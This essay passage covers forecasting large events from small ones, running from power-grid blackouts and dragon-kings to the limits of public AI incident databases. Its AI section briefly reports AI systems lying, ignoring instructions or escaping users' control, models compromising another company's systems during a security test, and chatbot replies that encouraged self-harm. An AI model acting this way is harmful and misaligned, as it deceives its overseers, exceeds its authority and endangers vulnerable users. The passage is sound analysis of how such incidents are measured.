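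According to Dobson and colleagues, blackouts themselves keep a grid near the threshold by prompting repairs and upgrades. When a grid has plenty of spare capacity, blackouts are rare, spending on new lines seems wasteful, and growing demand uses up the spare capacity. When little is left, blackouts become common and engineers strengthen the parts that failed. Growing demand corresponds to the grains falling on the sandpile, and upgrades correspond to the grains leaving at its edge.

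Researchers from Oak Ridge, PSERC and Alaska tested the idea with a simulation called OPA, named after the three groups. At each step, the program raises every customer's demand slightly and knocks out some lines at random. Overloaded lines may then fail too. If this leads to a blackout, the program adds a little capacity to the lines involved. The average line settled at about 70% of its capacity, although nobody had set that figure. Blackout sizes followed a power law over some range, much like those in the North American data.

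The simulation shows that the feedback can work, but not that it does in real grids. The power law appeared only when the program coordinated new generators with new lines. Dobson and colleagues call it an open question how close real grids are to such an equilibrium. They add that some changes, such as a widespread move to local electricity generation, might suspend the load growth that drives the process.

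If the feedback does hold a grid near its critical point, there is a good case for extrapolating from its blackout record, because the grid of the next decade will resemble the grid of the last one despite higher demand and much new equipment. If the feedback is weak, the record may average over years in which the grid had very different margins.

### Suppressing small blackouts

Because of this feedback, preventing small blackouts can make large ones more frequent. In OPA, Dobson and colleagues simulated operators who kept overloaded lines from failing as long as fewer than ten were overloaded. Small outages became rarer, but after the grid had adjusted, large ones were more frequent than before.

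This happened because small blackouts had been prompting upgrades. Without them, demand kept growing while fewer lines gained capacity, and the margin shrank until larger failures triggered investment instead. When more than ten lines were overloaded at once, the operators' new skill no longer helped, and the grid had less spare capacity to absorb the extra load.

A forest thickens by itself once fire services put out its small fires, but a power grid loses its safety margin partly because people see few blackouts and conclude that they can load it more heavily. When people use small events to judge the risk and then act on that judgment, they change the risk.

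A forecaster who extrapolated from the small blackouts would predict fewer large blackouts just as they became more common. The effect on large blackouts therefore depends on how the small ones are prevented. Extra capacity on every line lowers the branching ratio for cascades of all sizes, at least until demand catches up. Emergency measures that work only while few lines are overloaded do not help once a cascade has grown past that point. Dobson and colleagues recommend judging any measure by its effect on small, medium and large blackouts together, over the years it takes the grid to readjust. Their result comes from one simulation of a 118-node test network, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is in real grids.

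### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first ever caused by excessive voltage.

The cascade spread through rising voltage rather than overloaded lines. Alternating-current grids carry reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing net work but affects the voltage. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When a plant disconnected to protect itself from high voltage, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rose for its neighbors.

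The first large disconnection, of 355 megawatts near Granada, came at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts in several provinces a second after that. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Automatic systems cut off customers, a defense designed for power shortages. ENTSO-E found that this could not stop a blackout caused by overvoltage, because disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further.

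Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, tested this account of the cascade on simulated networks. In three of them, a single event made 11, 4 and 17 other plants disconnect. When they added equipment to absorb the reactive power that the lost plants no longer absorbed, the numbers fell to 3, 1 and 2. This is good evidence that the loss of absorption can spread such a cascade from plant to plant.

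The blackout in Spain was still a cascade, and one could describe it with a branching ratio. But that ratio depended on the voltage margin, which load predicted poorly. Lighter loading makes a grid safer in the CASCADE model, whereas lighter loading on the lines in Spain helped push the voltage up.

One can reasonably argue that a size distribution fitted to earlier blackouts could have covered such an event. Engineers already prepare for the failures they expect, so large blackouts often involve rare or unanticipated ones, as Dobson and colleagues point out. A long record from many countries includes some events that were new when they happened. If new mechanisms keep appearing at the same rate, the fitted tail already includes their contribution, and a forecaster can estimate the probability of a total blackout without knowing what will cause it. Rouco (2026) notes in *The blackout of the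 Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* that the Spanish mainland had never had a total blackout before, so the estimate would have had to come from extrapolation or from data from other countries.

The argument fails if the rate of new mechanisms changes, and there are signs that it did. Twenty days after the Iberian blackout, high voltage also blacked out North Macedonia. If Europe had gone at least 20 years without an overvoltage blackout, the 3/n rule gives an earlier rate below 0.15 per year, and a chance below 1% of another within 20 days. This somewhat overstates the case, since one would group the two events only after seeing both, and in North Macedonia transformers disconnected rather than power plants. Still, both grids had lightly loaded lines and too few ways to hold the voltage down. Albustami and Taha expect such conditions to become more common as wind and solar plants replace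 conventional ones.

### Warnings in the voltage

Small events of the relevant kind preceded both blackouts, but they were not blackouts themselves. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026) reports that operators there had seen excessive voltage on spring and autumn nights in earlier years. On the night of the blackout, two transformers disconnected at 02:26. Operators reconnected them, but both had disconnected again by 03:34, almost an hour and a half before the blackout. An advance security check had rated the grid secure for power flows but predicted that the voltage would exceed the limit at every point of the 400-kilovolt network.

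In Spain, power companies and other grid users reported unstable voltage on January 31, March 19, April 22 and April 24. On the last two dates, the voltage at one substation moved by tens of kilovolts within minutes. But on April 28, the day of the blackout, the transmission voltage apparently stayed within its permitted range until 12:30. Rouco, Echavarren and Lobato (2026), in *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025*, argue that control rooms should have tracked how fast the voltage changed as well as its level. EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, also describes large, fast voltage swings as a precursor to instability.

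Rouco and colleagues chose their measure after the blackout, when they knew which days to look at, so it still needs to be tested on days when nothing happened. Two power companies, Endesa and Iberdrola, commissioned the study behind it and had a stake in who was blamed. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the Spanish grid, stressed instead that an accumulation of circumstances went far beyond the usual safety standard, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single component.

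Albustami and Taha think nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of events in the blackout, but that the weaknesses behind it were visible beforehand, such as the small gap between the permitted voltage and the voltage at which plants disconnect. Their screening method flagged the triggering event in a simulation of the blackout. It also flagged 45 of the 73 other events they tested, so operators could have learned from it that the grid was fragile, but not which event would bring it down.

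Rouco calculates how close the grid was to an overvoltage threshold. At one substation in the south, the grid could have lost about 1,270 megawatts of generation before the voltage rose uncontrollably, and the first three disconnections together exceeded that. With the mix of power plants that ran two days later, including five gas-fired units in the region, the margin would have been about 2,760 megawatts. It would have been about 2,960 if operators had not switched lines and other equipment in the half hour before the blackout. The switching damped oscillations in the grid, as intended, but also raised the voltage. The control parameter could therefore move a long way in an hour, much too fast to track by counting past blackouts.

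The feedback that Dobson and colleagues describe could not have kept the voltage margin in a safe range either. Overloaded lines had prompted repairs and upgrades for decades, but no overvoltage blackout had ever forced anyone to restore this margin. After the total blackout of April 28, operators kept more gas-fired units running in the south, and by Rouco's measure the voltage swings disappeared.

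A record of small blackouts is therefore good evidence about large ones to the extent that people keep responding to the same kind of failure, which keeps the grid in roughly the same condition. If nobody is restoring a margin, the record is evidence only about the conditions under which it was collected. Feedback can also push a control parameter toward its threshold, as some people expect when AI systems speed up AI research, and then even a recent record soon becomes outdated.

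## Large events that do not fit the power law of small ones

In the CASCADE model, either a few components of a heavily loaded grid fail or all of them do. In some other systems, small events follow a power law closely, but system-wide events happen far more often than that law implies. Sornette calls these system-wide events dragon-kings, because a king may be much richer than the distribution of his subjects' wealth would suggest, and a dragon is a different kind of animal from all the others.

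Calling an event a dragon-king implies that an extra mechanism, weak or absent in ordinary events, amplified it. Sornette adds that such a mechanism often takes time to develop, so people may be able to predict the event.

Sornette and Osorio present dragon-kings as a rebuttal to the black swan of Nassim Taleb's 2007 book. In their reading, a black swan comes from the same distribution as small events. As with large sandpile avalanches, people can estimate how often black swans happen but cannot predict a particular one. Extrapolating from small events underestimates how often dragon-kings happen, but a warning may be possible. Taleb uses "black swan" more broadly, for rare, high-impact events that people did not expect. A dragon-king can therefore also be a black swan to anyone who doesn't know its mechanism.

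### How materials break

The best evidence for dragon-kings comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers load materials until they break. Rock or composite material under load forms tiny cracks, and each crack gives off a burst of sound. In an experiment Sornette describes, Nechad and colleagues kept composite samples under constant load and recorded these bursts. The energies of the bursts followed a power law that stayed about the same throughout a sample's life. The final break then released many times more energy than the largest burst before it.

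Sornette and Ouillon (2012) report in *Dragon-kings*, an overview of the research, that Lei found the same pattern in rock. Main and Naylor find the evidence for dragon-kings among earthquakes far from compelling, but they too report that nearly all laboratory tests on rock end in an event much larger than the earlier ones.

Suppose a sample forms 10,000 cracks with a tail exponent of 1, and its final break releases a million times as much energy as the smallest crack. Under the power law, each crack has a one-in-a-million chance of being that large, so only about 1% of samples should have such an event, but all of them do under enough load.

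Most early cracks reflect processes at the scale of single grains. Lei suggests that a crack becomes hard to stop once it has grown past a critical size. Damage also makes further damage more likely. In a sense, the final break is a small crack that kept growing, but the obstacles that stopped the others can no longer stop it.

Whether a dragon-king occurs can depend on a property of the material that small cracks don't reveal. Sornette and Ouillon describe a computer model by Amitrano in which rock ranges from ductile (deforming gradually) to brittle. Small ruptures followed a power law, but abnormally large ones appeared only as the rock became more brittle.

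In some materials the sizes of small events do give a warning. Marković and Gros describe experiments by Friedman and colleagues on tiny metal crystals, which deform in sudden slips. Slip sizes followed a power law with a density exponent of 1.5 (a tail exponent of 0.5), up to a maximum that grew as

(f_c − f)^(−2),

where f is the stress and f_c its critical value. The largest expected slip is therefore a hundred times larger at 1% below the critical stress than at 10% below it. In Nechad's composites, where the distribution stayed the same, an observer would have had to watch something else, such as how fast new cracks were forming.

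### Coupling and differences between parts

Sornette uses a diagram with two axes, coupling and heterogeneity, to explain when dragon-kings occur. It applies to systems whose parts build up load slowly, release it quickly at a threshold and pass some of it on, as faults and neurons do. Coupling is how strongly one part's release pushes the others toward their thresholds. Heterogeneity is how much the parts differ, for example in their thresholds or how fast they load.

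If one part releases when its neighbor is almost at its own threshold, the neighbor releases too, and both start loading again from their lowest level. Unless they load at different speeds, they will reach their thresholds together next time, and their joint release can trigger other parts. Strong coupling and similar parts therefore favor large, synchronized events.

Li, Sornette and colleagues (2024), in *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes*, express the diagram as a ratio of coupling to heterogeneity.

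| Coupling relative to heterogeneity | What happens |
|---|---|
| Low | Parts release more or less independently |
| Intermediate | Cascades of many sizes, which can follow a power law |
| Higher | A similar range of cascades, plus occasional system-wide bursts |
| Very high | The whole system releases together, like fireflies flashing in unison |

Li and colleagues interpret the occasional bursts as episodes in which the system begins to synchronize but does not do so completely. The diagram is only qualitative. Its boundaries differ from system to system, and Sornette and Ouillon accept that some systems may depend on other properties altogether.

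Simulations of sliding blocks show the effect of coupling. Sachs and colleagues, whose work Sornette and Ouillon summarize, joined blocks with springs and pulled them across a rough surface at constant speed. They measured the size of an event by the number of blocks that slipped together. Stiffer springs produced larger events. With very stiff springs, all the blocks sometimes slipped at once, and this happened much more often than the power law for smaller slips implied.

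### Seizures in rats

Researchers can change the coupling within a brain, which they cannot do between real faults. Osorio, Frei and colleagues (2007), in *Epileptic Seizures*, first analyzed 16,032 seizures that an algorithm had detected in recordings from 60 people with epilepsy. They defined a seizure's energy as its peak intensity times its duration. The energies roughly followed a power law with a tail exponent of about 2/3, the same as for the seismic moments of earthquakes in southern California.

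They predicted from the diagram that stronger coupling between neurons would add seizures of a characteristic size. They tested this by giving 19 rats the highest survivable dose of 3-MPA, a drug that causes seizures. The seizure energies again followed a power law, but with a "shoulder" of extra large seizures. Many seizures also came about 13 seconds apart, a sign of the regular rhythm that synchronization should produce. Sornette reports that in nine other rats given low doses, seizure energies followed a power law without the shoulder.

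This is better evidence than a single unusual event, because the researchers made the prediction first and the large seizures were frequent. But the dose is only an indirect measure of coupling, and the drug may have changed the brain in other ways. The experiment did not vary heterogeneity. If the low-dose rats had fewer seizures, a shoulder would also have been harder to see in their data.

Experiments on brain tissue provide similar evidence. According to Sornette and Ouillon, slightly weakening the signals that excite neurons removed the tail of large bursts of activity, while slightly weakening the signals that inhibit them added a separate group of very large bursts. However, Marković and Gros note that researchers still disagree about whether bursts of brain activity follow a power law at all. In recordings from awake cats, for example, Touboul and Destexhe found that an exponential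 distribution fit better than a power law.

### Self-organized bistability

A system can also bring itself to a point where dragon-kings keep occurring. In the ordinary sandpile, sustained activity appears gradually as the density of grains rises past the critical value. *Self-Organized Bistability Associated with First-Order Phase Transitions* (di Santo, Burioni and colleagues, 2016) studies piles in which sustained activity appears abruptly. Over a range of densities, such a pile can be either quiet or active, much as a lake can be either clear or murky. The same feedback as in the ordinary pile keeps the density near this range, so the paper calls the behavior self-organized bistability.

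The model is a sandpile in which toppling squares scatter their grains randomly among their neighbors, with one added rule. A square that receives grains from several neighbors at once becomes easier to topple for one step. This imitates real sand, where moving grains drag others along.

With this rule, the pile had two kinds of avalanche. Most followed a power law, but a few swept through the entire pile at nearly regular intervals. The power law was also steeper than in the ordinary pile, with a density exponent of about 1.5 instead of 1.26 (a tail exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.26). At these exponents, an avalanche that has reached a given size has a 1% chance of growing to 10,000 times that size in the modified pile, compared with 9% in the ordinary one. Someone who saw only the small avalanches would therefore conclude that the modified pile was safer.

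Sornette and Osorio describe an earlier sandpile model by Gil and Sornette that was misleading in the same way. When coupling was strong and noise was weak, system-wide avalanches appeared and the power law for smaller ones became steeper.

The modified pile has a power law because its density hovers around the value at which the quiet and active states are equally stable. At that density, a patch of activity is as likely to grow as to shrink. This gives the same tail exponent, 0.5, as a branching process with a branching ratio of 1, so an observer could easily mistake the pile for an ordinary critical system.

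When the density is a little higher, the active state is more stable than the quiet one, and a large enough patch can take over the pile. The advantage of being active grows with the patch's area, while the cost of maintaining a boundary with the quiet region grows with its circumference. For a round patch of radius R, the two are equal when

πR² × Δ = 2πR × D, or R = 2D/Δ,

where Δ is the advantage of the active state per unit of area and D measures the cost of the boundary. Smaller patches usually die out, whereas larger ones spread across the pile at a steady speed. di Santo and colleagues call this argument heuristic because it leaves out noise. It explains why the small avalanches don't reveal the large ones: their power law comes from patches below the critical radius.

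How often system-wide avalanches occur depends on how abrupt the transition is. If the jump in activity is very small, noise smooths it out and the pile behaves like an ordinary pile. If the jump is large, system-wide avalanches dominate and the small ones have a clear maximum size. When the jump is intermediate, according to *Feedback mechanisms for self-organization to the edge of a phase transition* (2020), a clean power law can extend over many orders of magnitude and still end in a bump of system-wide avalanches. *Self-organized bistability and its possible relevance for brain dynamics* (2019) reports that this bump occurs at any finite system size.

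These models may describe real sand better than the original sandpile model does. Early experimenters who looked for a power law in real piles found huge, nearly periodic avalanches instead. *Feedback mechanisms for self-organization to the edge of a phase transition* suggests that some experiments on tiny fractures may fit the theory too.

Regular intervals also make the 3/n rule unreliable, because the rule assumes independent events. Suppose a pile needs about 50,000 grains to refill after each system-wide avalanche, and an observer has watched 40,000 grains fall since the last one. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/40,000 per grain, so the chance of a system-wide avalanche over the next 10,000 grains would be at most 53%, even though one is due at around the end of that period.

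### Testing for outliers

Outside laboratories and simulations, researchers usually have only one or two candidate dragon-kings, and Main and Naylor warn that a power law can produce a striking largest event by chance. The chance that the largest event is at least c times the size of the second largest is c^(−a), where a is the tail exponent, no matter how many events there are. The largest event is therefore at least ten times the second largest in 10% of records if the tail exponent is 1, and in 22% if it is 2/3. Someone who searches many records and tests only the most striking ones will find false dragon-kings.

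Pisarenko and Sornette (2011), in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, proposed a test that works even with a few dozen events. It ranks the events by size and measures the gaps between the logarithms of neighboring sizes. Under a power law, the gap between the largest and second-largest event averages 1/a, the next gap averages 1/(2a), and the k-th averages 1/(ka). Multiplying the k-th gap by k makes them all comparable. The test statistic for r suspected dragon-kings is

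T = (average of the top r rescaled gaps) / (average of the other rescaled gaps).

Under a power law, T is usually close to 1, and the probability of a larger value doesn't depend on the exponent. With 20 events and one suspected outlier, T has a 10% chance of being about 2.4 or more. If the tail exponent is 1, the largest event must be about 12 times as large as the second largest for T to reach that value.

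Pisarenko and Sornette use 10% as their cutoff. This is lenient because one in ten pure power laws would then appear to have a dragon-king. They tried the test on city sizes in 13 countries. In their main comparisons, it picked out London in Great Britain, and Moscow and Saint Petersburg in Russia. Two countries out of 13 is hardly more than the 1.3 expected by chance.

The results also depended on how Pisarenko and Sornette measured a city's size and how many cities they compared. London counted as a dragon-king when they used city boundaries but not the whole built-up area, and the reverse was true of Paris. The result for Paris was much stronger than the one for London, with a probability of only 0.7% under a power law. None of the largest American urban areas stood out among the top 39, but New York, Los Angeles and Chicago did when compared with only the next 11. Pisarenko and Sornette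 suggest defining a dragon-king relative to a stated number of smaller events, which makes the claim clearer, but researchers would still have to choose that number before looking at the data.

Whether a large event counts as an outlier can depend on which data the power law is fitted to. Sornette and Ouillon report that Janczura and Weron had this problem with insurance losses from catastrophes between 1990 and 2004. The two largest losses were outliers from a power law fitted to all the data, but even Hurricane Andrew and the September 11 attacks did not stand out when only the upper tail was fitted. Large falls in the Nasdaq stock index gave similarly conflicting results. Sornette and Ouillon argue from this conflict that the largest falls follow a different distribution from the rest. That is fair, but a distribution can change shape at large sizes without any special mechanism.

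Several dragon-kings in one record can hide one another by making the tail look heavier, an error called masking. They can also make ordinary events look like outliers, which is called swamping. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) presents a modified test that reduces masking.

Sornette responds well to the complaint about measures of size by pointing out that the wrong measure can hide a real dragon-king. Suppose the stock market falls by 10% in a day about once every four years, or one trading day in a thousand. If days were independent, three such falls in a row would happen about once every four million years. Yet crashes of that size have happened several times in recent decades, because one fall makes another more likely. Someone who looks only at single days would see three ordinary large losses and miss the crash.

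### Evidence about the mechanism

Direct evidence of a different mechanism is more convincing than a statistical outlier. In December 1999, a storm in Venezuela dropped 410 millimeters of rain on an airport in one day. The airport's previous daily record, since 1961, was 140 millimeters. According to Sornette and Ouillon, Süveges and Davison separated the airport's extreme rainfall into long wet periods, whose rainfall has a heavy tail, and one-day storms, whose rainfall has an upper limit. The 1999 storm belonged to the long wet periods. Records of earlier wet periods would therefore have helped to estimate the risk of such a storm, but records of one-day storms would not have helped, however many there were.

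Relying on mechanisms can also make the hypothesis hard to refute. Sornette and Ouillon count hurricanes as dragon-kings because they sustain themselves, unlike ordinary storms, although the largest rain events are rarer than a power law implies. Li and colleagues define dragon-kings as arising within a system but then give a meteorite strike as an example of a possible cause. If either unusual size or an unusual mechanism is enough, almost any disaster can qualify. Yet extrapolating from small events underestimates the danger only when large events are more frequent than the power law implies.

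The evidence remains weak for earthquakes, as the dispute over characteristic earthquakes suggests. Li and colleagues cite simulations in which one class of earthquakes stops by itself and reaches at most magnitude 6 to 6.5, while others continue until they meet a strong barrier. They propose that the Gutenberg-Richter law describes only the first class. But the worldwide record that Corral and González analyzed has no break near magnitude 6.5, and Li and colleagues write that seismology still lacks a usable way to test whether large earthquakes are special.

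### Can people see a dragon-king coming?

The most practical claimed success is with rocket pressure tanks. As engineers raise the load on a tank, the cracking accelerates, and Sornette fits a curve to this acceleration to estimate when the tank will break. He reports that the European aerospace industry uses the method routinely. Sornette and Ouillon also cite a June 2008 forecast that the oil price would collapse, which it began to do in July.

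Tanks are a favorable case for prediction because engineers control the load, know which object will fail and can repeat the test. Nobody has that much information about a fault or a market. The oil forecast was made in advance, but one success means little without a count of the false alarms and missed crashes. Marković and Gros say only that prediction may be possible in certain cases.

An event with its own mechanism can still come without warning. Sornette and Ouillon acknowledge that dragon-kings may occur at random times if only the size of the system controls them. Given enough past examples, people could then estimate how often dragon-kings happen, but not when the next one will come.

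A clean power law among small events therefore does not show that the largest event will follow it. Predicting whether it will requires looking at how the parts interact. Warning signs include parts becoming more tightly connected or more alike, as when many AI systems run on the same model, and activity that makes further activity disproportionately easier. In the sliding-block simulations, an observer could have measured the stiffness of the springs before the first system-wide slip.

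## What the record of AI incidents measures

Researchers could look for dragon-kings among cracks and seizures because instruments had recorded the energy of each one. No instrument detects AI incidents, so someone has to notice the harm, connect it to an AI system and tell others. An editor or a program then classifies the report as an incident or excludes it.

### The four main records

The AI Incident Database relies on contributors to send in reports, mostly news articles they happened to read. Editors sort the reports into numbered incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, of which 123 named people had made 4,932. An event qualifies if it involves an AI system and an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*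 explains that the editors work from a growing set of rules because computer scientists don't agree on what counts as AI. Recent entries include a note-taking program that falsely added psychedelic mushrooms to a patient's medical record and a police officer who tracked a woman with license-plate readers.

By late September 2026, the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1697. Its quarterly roundups list 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 109 for February to April 2026 (Atherton, 2026). The database added the next 227 in less than five months, so the pace rose from about 36 a month to almost 50.

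Much of that apparent rise in harm may come from the editors' work. Atherton spent part of the spring searching Balkan news sources for cases the database had missed. The summer's additions include a cluster from Kosovo and some older chatbot cases. The AI Incident Database warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The entries added in September 2026 include a police case from 2022 and a knife attack from 2024.

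The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from this database, so it is not an independent count. It adds severity scores from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyzes a version of the tracker from June 2026 with 1,498 incidents.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models classify each group as an incident, a hazard that could plausibly lead to one, or neither. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor in mid-2026. The OECD site later showed about 17,629 incidents and hazards combined, but also reported that incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news. The monitor groups articles within a four-day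 window, so it can count an event again if newspapers cover it again later.

The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience with government funding, collects public posts on X about AI systems that escaped their users' control, lied or ignored instructions. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) puts the observatory's count at 158 reports in June 2026, 306 in July and 1,664 for the year to that point. Most of the incidents caused no significant harm, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

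The increase from June to July would be too large to be chance if people posted independently of one another, but they probably don't, since one widely shared story can prompt others to post theirs. The count also depends on how many people use AI systems and how many of them are on X.

These records count different things, so adding them together would make no sense. In *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), the OECD monitor logged the Observatory's entire July total as a single incident.

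### Incidents inside AI companies

The public records can include only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of episodes of problematic model behavior that Mills reported for Axios in September 2026. If there were 20,000, they would outnumber the incidents in the AI Incident Database by about twelve to one. Most were not known to have caused harm, so the difference doesn't mean that the database missed thousands of harmful events. The episodes could still help estimate risk, much as earthquakes too weak to feel help seismologists. But to use them this way, outsiders would need to know what the companies counted as an episode and how many tasks the models had run.

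Some incidents remained unknown even to the companies involved. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a security test that OpenAI ran in the summer of 2026 with too few safeguards to stop its models from compromising another AI company's systems. Other developers soon found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Before that summer, an outsider might have applied the 3/n rule to the absence of known incidents and concluded that they were rare. The rule would have failed because nobody had looked carefully enough.

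Earlier public counts therefore gave little warning of the security incidents that became public that summer and autumn. The Observatory's count nearly doubled two months before Mills's report, but that count came from public posts, and at least some of the episodes Mills described happened in the companies' own tests. It is also hard to say how much of the blame belongs to AI. In OpenAI's case, the models carried out the intrusion, but people had designed the test and its safeguards.

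AI's part in cyberattacks is even harder to measure from outside the companies. Attackers don't reveal how many attacks they attempt, and failed ones go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues therefore classify the trend in harm from AI-related cyberattacks as impossible to determine from public data. A rise in successful attacks could mean that AI has made each attempt more dangerous, or only that there were more attempts.

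Important evidence can also appear without any incident. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. This is a reason to expect new kinds of attack, but a count of attacks would not include it because it was a laboratory demonstration.

### Reporting bias

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an event must pass six filters to enter a public database. The harm has to be detectable, and someone must recognize AI's part in it, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition.

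Small changes at each filter can combine into a large change in the count. If half of the events that reach each of the six filters pass it, 1.6% of all events end up in the database. If 60% pass each one, 4.7% do. The count would then almost triple with no change in the number of harmful events.

Incidents are more likely to be recorded when the harm is sudden and dramatic and the people harmed can complain in English. Growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that a journalist could report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 1,331 incidents involving children.

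Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a constant bias cancels out when one compares two years. They are right about constant biases, but public attention to AI changes, and the databases can influence it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline presented this as the finding of a study.

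Abraham and colleagues also tested the AI Incident Database against California's collision records for self-driving cars. The state requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, it received up to 22 reports a month, while the database never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, so one accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. Allowing for reporting delays raised the correlation to 0.20 at most.

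The test is a little unfair, because the database covers the whole world and includes Teslas that a human was supervising. The test also covers only one kind of AI, but journalists follow self-driving cars closely, so there is little reason to expect better results for kinds of AI that get less attention.

### What a size distribution would need

Extrapolating from small AI incidents to large ones would require a common measure of harm, a size above which the record is complete, and a measure of exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for harm.

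The MIT scores come closest to a common measure. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* defines a score of 1 as negligible harm. In the version Giudici and colleagues used, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents have that score for direct financial harm, and ten have the maximum score of 5. The scores only rank incidents, so they show that a 4 is worse than a 3 but not by how much.

Extrapolating from these scores is almost meaningless. Of the incidents that score at least 1, roughly one in 130 scores 5. If financial harm follows a power law and each level begins at a fixed multiple of the harm at the level below, the forecast depends almost entirely on the multiple that someone chooses.

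| Each level begins at | Implied tail exponent | Share of level-5 incidents with at least 1,000 times the minimum harm for level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the level below | about 1.8 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 3 times the level below | about 1.1 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 times the level below | about 0.5 | 1 in 40 |

Giudici and colleagues avoid choosing a multiple by measuring how unevenly incidents are spread across the levels. By this measure, environmental harm is the most concentrated of the ten kinds, because almost every incident is at the same low level. According to MIT, only one incident scores above 1 for direct environmental damage. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value on their index does not mean greater severity.

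Nobody seems to have fitted a size distribution to the harm from AI incidents. The closest attempt is *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents and fitted a power law to the number of reports per incident. *RiskNet* reports an exponent of about 2.53 but does not state whether it is a density or a tail exponent.

Even as a measure of attention, the power law fits the largest incidents poorly. About 1,900 incidents had more than 20 reports. Extending the power law from there predicts about 11 incidents with more than 151 reports if 2.53 is the tail exponent, or about 86 if it is the density exponent, but there were none. The grouping method may have set this limit. For each report, the program looked up the 150 most similar reports by each of two measures, and it grouped reports only if every pair matched. The largest group contained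 151 reports, the same number as one report plus 150 matches.

A forecaster would also need to know how an incident's chance of being reported depends on its size. If the true tail exponent were 1, but an incident were twice as likely to enter the database as one a tenth of its size, the recorded exponent would be 0.7. Compared with the smallest incidents, those 10,000 times larger would seem 16 times more common than they are. Seismologists can avoid this error by leaving out earthquakes too small for their instruments to detect reliably, but nobody knows the equivalent cutoff for AI incidents.

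Reporting laws don't yet solve this. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's requirement covers only a handful of frontier developers, and only catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and losses of control. The companies don't have to make these reports public. The European Union's rules cover more systems, but different authorities receive the reports, and none has a mandate to combine or publish them. Researchers will therefore still have to rely on the news for records of small incidents, while governments may hold the best records of large ones.

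### Counting opportunities for harm

Mengesha and colleagues use a case study to show how much exposure matters. They examined conversations in which people in the United States told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counted a response as harmful if it encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
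| Harmful responses implied by those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of entries in the database rose sixfold. The number of harmful responses those entries implied rose at least 5,000-fold, mainly because two of the 2025 entries summarized wider patterns. The estimated total number of harmful responses rose only 1.7-fold, and the rate per conversation fell by almost half. Someone relying on the database would have concluded correctly that total harm had risen, but wrongly that the risk per conversation had risen too.

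These estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues applied figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT to every chatbot. Allowing for this uncertainty, they give a probability of only 59% that the number of such conversations rose while the risk in each one fell.

Miles driven are a natural measure of exposure for self-driving cars. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents per mile seemed to decline between late 2020 and late 2024 while the raw count stayed flat, although the decline was not statistically significant. For deepfakes, they had to estimate exposure from the popularity of software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. That popularity is a poor measure of how many people use the software or how often they use it to deceive someone.

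### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses

The insurance proposal *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates incidents per use for frontier AI as a whole. Its incident index combines database entries, lawsuits and the safety disclosures of OpenAI and Anthropic, and its usage index combines user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per use fell by about 80%.

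The decline doesn't depend on any single data source. The ratio is 20% of its 2023 level with all sources included, and between 11% and 31% when any one is left out. But this check can't rule out errors that the sources share. The incident index also has only three annual values, and it mixes harm that happened with harm that companies prevented. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* itself suggests that public databases miss a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the decline look larger than it is.

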